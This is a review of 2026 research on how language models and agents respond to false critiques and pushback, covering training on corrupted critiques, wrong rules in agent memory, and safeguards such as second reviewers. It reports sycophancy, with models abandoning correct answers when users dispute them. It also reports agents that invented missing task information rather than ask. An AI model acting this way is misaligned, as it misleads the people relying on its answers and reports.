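Many language models abandon a correct answer as soon as a user disputes it. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on factual questions, fact-checking and math problems in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. When a model had answered correctly, a simulated user proposed a specific wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. On average, Llama-3.2-3B then switched to a wrong answer 73.6% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 70.5%, Gemma-3-4B 49.9% and Qwen3-8B 17.1%.

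On questions the models had got wrong, a reference note containing true evidence led them to correct themselves 54% to 64% of the time. Both Llama models therefore accepted unsupported false corrections more often than supported true ones, although the two tests used different questions. When the user presented the same note as a personal opinion, corrections fell to between 40% and 56%, so the models were responding partly to who was speaking.

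Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied eleven frontier models in about 760,000 controlled replays. Some of their scripted replies asserted the opposite verdict, and others only challenged the model's answer. A model's rank on one kind of reply barely predicted its rank on the other. A developer who finds that an agent holds firm against "Are you sure?" still has to test it against a critic who confidently names a false fault.

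Even an undeserved rejection can be useful, because it makes the model look again. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, answered every reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", whether or not the model had been right. If *a* is the share of first answers that were right, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model then corrects, and *k* the share of right answers that it abandons, its accuracy changes by

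$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

The challenge helps only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). Qwen3-4B got 66.0% of a set of general-knowledge questions right. With room for a full reply, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. An agent with the same two rates that already handled 90% of refunds properly would lose about eight points. (Real rates vary with the task. On an easier set of science questions, Qwen3-4B abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers and gained 3.9 points.)

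Other small models do much worse. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers under pushback and corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. By Lee's formula, pushback would raise their accuracy only if it started below 25%.

Lee also found that most of the benefit disappeared when replies were short. When Qwen3-4B had only 96 tokens to respond, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers instead of 43.2%, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Telling the model not to change its answer without a reason made no measurable difference.

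Even a deserved rejection can do harm if it is too vague. In an experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues that used planted errors, a bare "wrong" usually helped Gemini 3 Flash a little. But for one of the four types of error, it lowered the share of successful revisions from 84.8% to 79.6%, while a comment on what was wrong raised the share to 91.1%.

### Training on damaged critiques

Training on bad critiques affects every later task, not just the one being revised. In the most direct test, *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model drafted captions for short videos. Trained experts critiqued each draft, and the model revised it to follow the critique. The experts edited each critique until the revised caption was accurate, and then a second reviewer checked the result.

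The researchers then used language models to damage the critiques in one way at a time. If a critique read "the man is wearing black, not white", the inaccurate version might change black to blue, and the version without a fix would say only that the man is not wearing white. To make a critique incomplete, they removed one of its corrections. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on each set to write, judge, critique and revise captions. Its captions and critiques were scored on how closely their wording matched the experts' versions. The judging task was to pick the better of two captions, so guessing would score 50%.

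| Critiques used in training | Caption score | Picked the better caption | Critique score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by a second reviewer | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Before the second check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Without the fix | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw the video | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |
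| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro without the video | 10.9 | 44.5% | 21.1 |
| None, captions only | 12.0 | 50.9% | 5.5 |

Training with inaccurate critiques produced captions no better than training on captions alone, and it left the model slightly worse than chance at picking the better caption. Training with critiques that named the fault but not the fix still beat training on captions alone on every measure, though some of that advantage may come from the judging and revision exercises, which the captions-only model never had. Gemini's critiques were least useful when it couldn't see the video. A critic judging an agent's refund decision would be similarly limited if it couldn't see the fare rules.

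Some of the "incomplete" critiques were false. If a critique contained only one correction, the instructions were to replace it with a statement that the caption was accurate and needed no edits.

Cen and colleagues also don't say whether they made new revised captions from the damaged critiques. The paper's Appendix E describes changes to the critiques only. If the captions stayed the same, wrong critiques can ruin training even when the corrected work beside them is right. If the captions changed too, the model was also learning from worse captions. The judging results suggest a problem beyond the critiques, because the labels for that task came from people's ratings of the captions. Either the false critiques interfered with what the model learned from correct labels, or the damage reached other parts of the training data.

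The general result probably holds for agents, since a critique that blames the wrong step is a bad training target in any field, but the drops are unlikely to be the same size. The researchers set out to damage every critique that contained a correction, whereas the airline's critic errs one time in ten. A caption also involves no tool calls or later consequences. Finally, this model learned to write the critiques, whereas methods that use a critique only to obtain a revision could discard many bad critiques by testing the revision.

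Vagueness did less harm in a study of math training, *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026). A student model rewrote its failed solutions from the last error a teacher had pointed out, then learned from the rewrites. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 54.7% with this method and 50.1% with ordinary on-policy distillation. Replacing the critiques and the reference answers with generic feedback lowered the score by only 1.5 points. Giving the student the right answer without a critique lowered it by 5.9 points, probably because the student learned to jump to an answer without correcting its reasoning.

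*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) separated critiques into a quotation of the faulty passage and a reason why it was wrong. The quotation concentrated the training signal on the error, while the reason moved the model's predictions away from it. A critique that identifies the faulty step without explaining the fault would therefore lack the part that changes the predictions in the right direction.

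### Random mistakes and habits

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, tested random and systematic errors while training image generators. If a user asks for four monkeys and the image shows three, a critic rewrites the request in more detail. The same image model then reads the rewritten request and acts as the teacher in a form of self-distillation.

The researchers first replaced some critiques with critiques of other failed images. For one generator, SD3.5-M, replacing a quarter of the critiques lowered the score from 30.9 to 30.4, and replacing half lowered it to 28.4, still far above the 19.6 it had before training. They then used a critic that still diagnosed errors but added warm sunset light to every rewritten request. With two existing training methods, the share of images showing a sunset rose from less than 3% to between 82% and almost 100%.

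Random mistakes largely cancel out because they push the model in different directions, but a habit pushes it the same way every time. The sunset critic was also right about the faults. If a refund critic correctly points out that the agent didn't check the fare rules, but always adds that it should apologize at length, the result could likewise be an agent that apologizes to everyone.

Li and colleagues found a way to remove the habit. Their critic writes the new request as a template with a blank, and the researchers fill one copy with what the user wanted ("four") and another with what the image showed ("three"). They train the model on the difference between the teacher's predictions for the two copies. The sunset appears in both copies, so it cancels out. With this method, the share of sunset images stayed between 1.2% and 2.4%. For the refund agent, this would mean comparing two hints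 that differ only in whether the agent checked the fare rules.

Training on bad critiques can also make a model a worse critic. In the video experiment, the score for the model's own critiques fell from 41.7 to 21.9 after it trained on inaccurate ones. A grader can also learn a critic's views from written comments alone. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a smaller grader that learned from an expert grader's written comments closed about 80% of the performance gap, as much as one that also saw the expert's scores. If the expert held a false belief about refund approvals, the smaller grader would presumably learn it just as efficiently.

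### Wrong lessons in memory

If the airline turns the false critique into a written rule, "Get approval for refunds over $500", the agent will read it in every later task. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, measured the immediate effect of wrong rules on 30 tasks in simulated apps. For each situation, GPT-5.5 wrote one correct rule and one wrong one. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23% of the tasks without any rules, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the wrong ones. With the wrong rules, it completed only one task fewer than with no rules, but half as many as with the correct ones.

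Over time, a wrong rule can produce evidence that seems to support it. An agent that follows the approval rule will leave records of successful refunds in which it first asked for approval. A model that later draws lessons from those records may treat approval as necessary and write the rule again, even if an employee has deleted the original. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. In most of the six settings they examined, rules derived from tasks that had used a suspect rule were more likely to be suspect themselves. However, they called a rule suspect if the agent succeeded less often on tasks where it had read the rule, and those tasks may have been harder.

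*MemDoctor* (2026) tracked errors planted in the memory of an assistant that also handles images. 80% of the altered facts and 65% of the omissions persisted to the end of the conversation. The failure rate was 43 percentage points higher with altered facts than with harmless edits, and the assistant quoted the altered record in 97% of its wrong answers. Without feedback, it found nothing wrong in two thirds of these cases. When told that an answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the error to how it had answered, because the record in memory seemed to support the answer. A false entry can therefore make it harder for an assistant to use a correct rejection.

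These were false facts rather than false critiques, but a refund agent with a bad rule would have the same problem, because it could point to the rule and conclude that the fault lay elsewhere.

Errors can also spread without anyone writing a rule, since agents imitate the past attempts they retrieve. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), adding noise to a driving agent's initial memory made its performance drop rapidly within 500 runs. Correcting the agent in conversation may not be enough to stop errors from spreading. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that repairing what had been written to memory worked better than repairing the questions and feedback that carried the error forward, and that doing both almost eliminated the error.

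### Testing the revision

The most obvious safeguard is to keep a critique only if the resulting revision passes a test. Suppose 10% of critiques are wrong, and a right critique leads to a passing revision 90% of the time but a wrong one only 20% of the time. The test would then keep 83% of all critiques, made up of 81% that are right and 2% that are wrong, so about 2.4% of the kept critiques would be wrong.

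A test is less likely to catch a critique that is only partly true. If the critic names both the fare rules and the missing approval, the agent will check the rules, decline the refund and pass the test, so the false part of the critique will be kept along with the true part.

The measured results are mixed. In one comparison, Li and colleagues fine-tuned generators only on new images that the critic had accepted. Qwen-Image scored 38.6 with this filter, compared with 34.8 when it learned from the rewritten requests without it. SD3.5-M scored almost the same either way, and FLUX.2-klein fell from 23.5 before training to 8.6 with the filter. The training method changed along with the filter, so the filter may not have caused the drop.

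### Adding a second reviewer

Adding a second reviewer in the video experiment raised the caption score from 14.8 to 18.2 and the accuracy of picking the better caption from 73.1% to 89.8%. The refund calculation suggests why. If two critics are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, they name the same fault in about 81% of cases. When they agree, they are wrong only 0.4% of the time. The airline could use those critiques and send the rest to an employee. GATES, a method described in *A Brief Overview* (2026), similarly trains a model on what several sampled attempts by its tutor agree on.

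Agreement between two critics is weak evidence that they are right if both lack the same information. Zeng and colleagues saw their students do worse when the expert had no reference solution, and a second expert without it could easily repeat the first one's mistakes. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) addresses this by giving the critic its own copy of the agent's apps, where it can read anything but change nothing. The critic must check the work against the live data before giving a verdict. In the refund example, it could look up the ticket and see that the fare was non-refundable. In one version, the agent must then carry out the critic's corrected step exactly as written, including any mistake the check missed.

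Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review new lessons before an agent stored them. In WebShop, this raised the agent's success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. But even the approved lessons hurt an agent that normally worked from its past records instead of lessons. Adding them lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

### Asking, rewarding and resisting

An agent that receives a vague critique could ask what it should have done differently, but agents often don't. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) tests agents that can put questions to a simulated user, and describes some that noticed a problem with the task but made up the missing information instead of asking. Others asked several questions at once and mixed up the answers, or got a correct answer and then forgot an earlier requirement. These descriptions of common failures don't measure how much clarification improves a critique.

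Adding the scalar reward gives the agent a second source of information when a critique is wrong. If a false critique leads to a failed revision, Song and colleagues' self-distillation method can make that revision less likely. But a reward doesn't guarantee improvement. *Critique-GRPO*, which combines critiques with rewards, improved models in its own tests but left both Qwen3 students below their starting scores in the math study with generic feedback.

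Developers can also train a model to resist false corrections, at the risk of making it resist true ones. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep its correct answers under pressure. On fact-checking questions, it then abandoned correct answers 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also accepted true evidence about 50 points less often. Training on both skills together, resisting false corrections and accepting true ones, reduced this tradeoff but did not remove it. For Qwen3-8B, which was already fairly resistant, the joint training failed to improve both skills on three of the four sets of questions.

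A more radical safeguard is to delete lessons after use. Wang and colleagues' agent kept its raw records, wrote advice for each new task when past results suggested that advice would help, and deleted it afterward. Averaged over three models and three environments, it succeeded in 59.9% of tasks, compared with 53.5% for agents that only reread their records and 49.0% for agents that stored their lessons. In a direct comparison, deleting the advice instead of saving it raised success by 3.3 to 28.0 points. But the agent also loses its good rules, so an airline's agent would have to work out "check the fare rules" again from old failures each time a customer asked for a refund. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* offers a compromise in which agents may keep a lesson but must record when it applies, when it doesn't, and which observation showed that the original decision was wrong.
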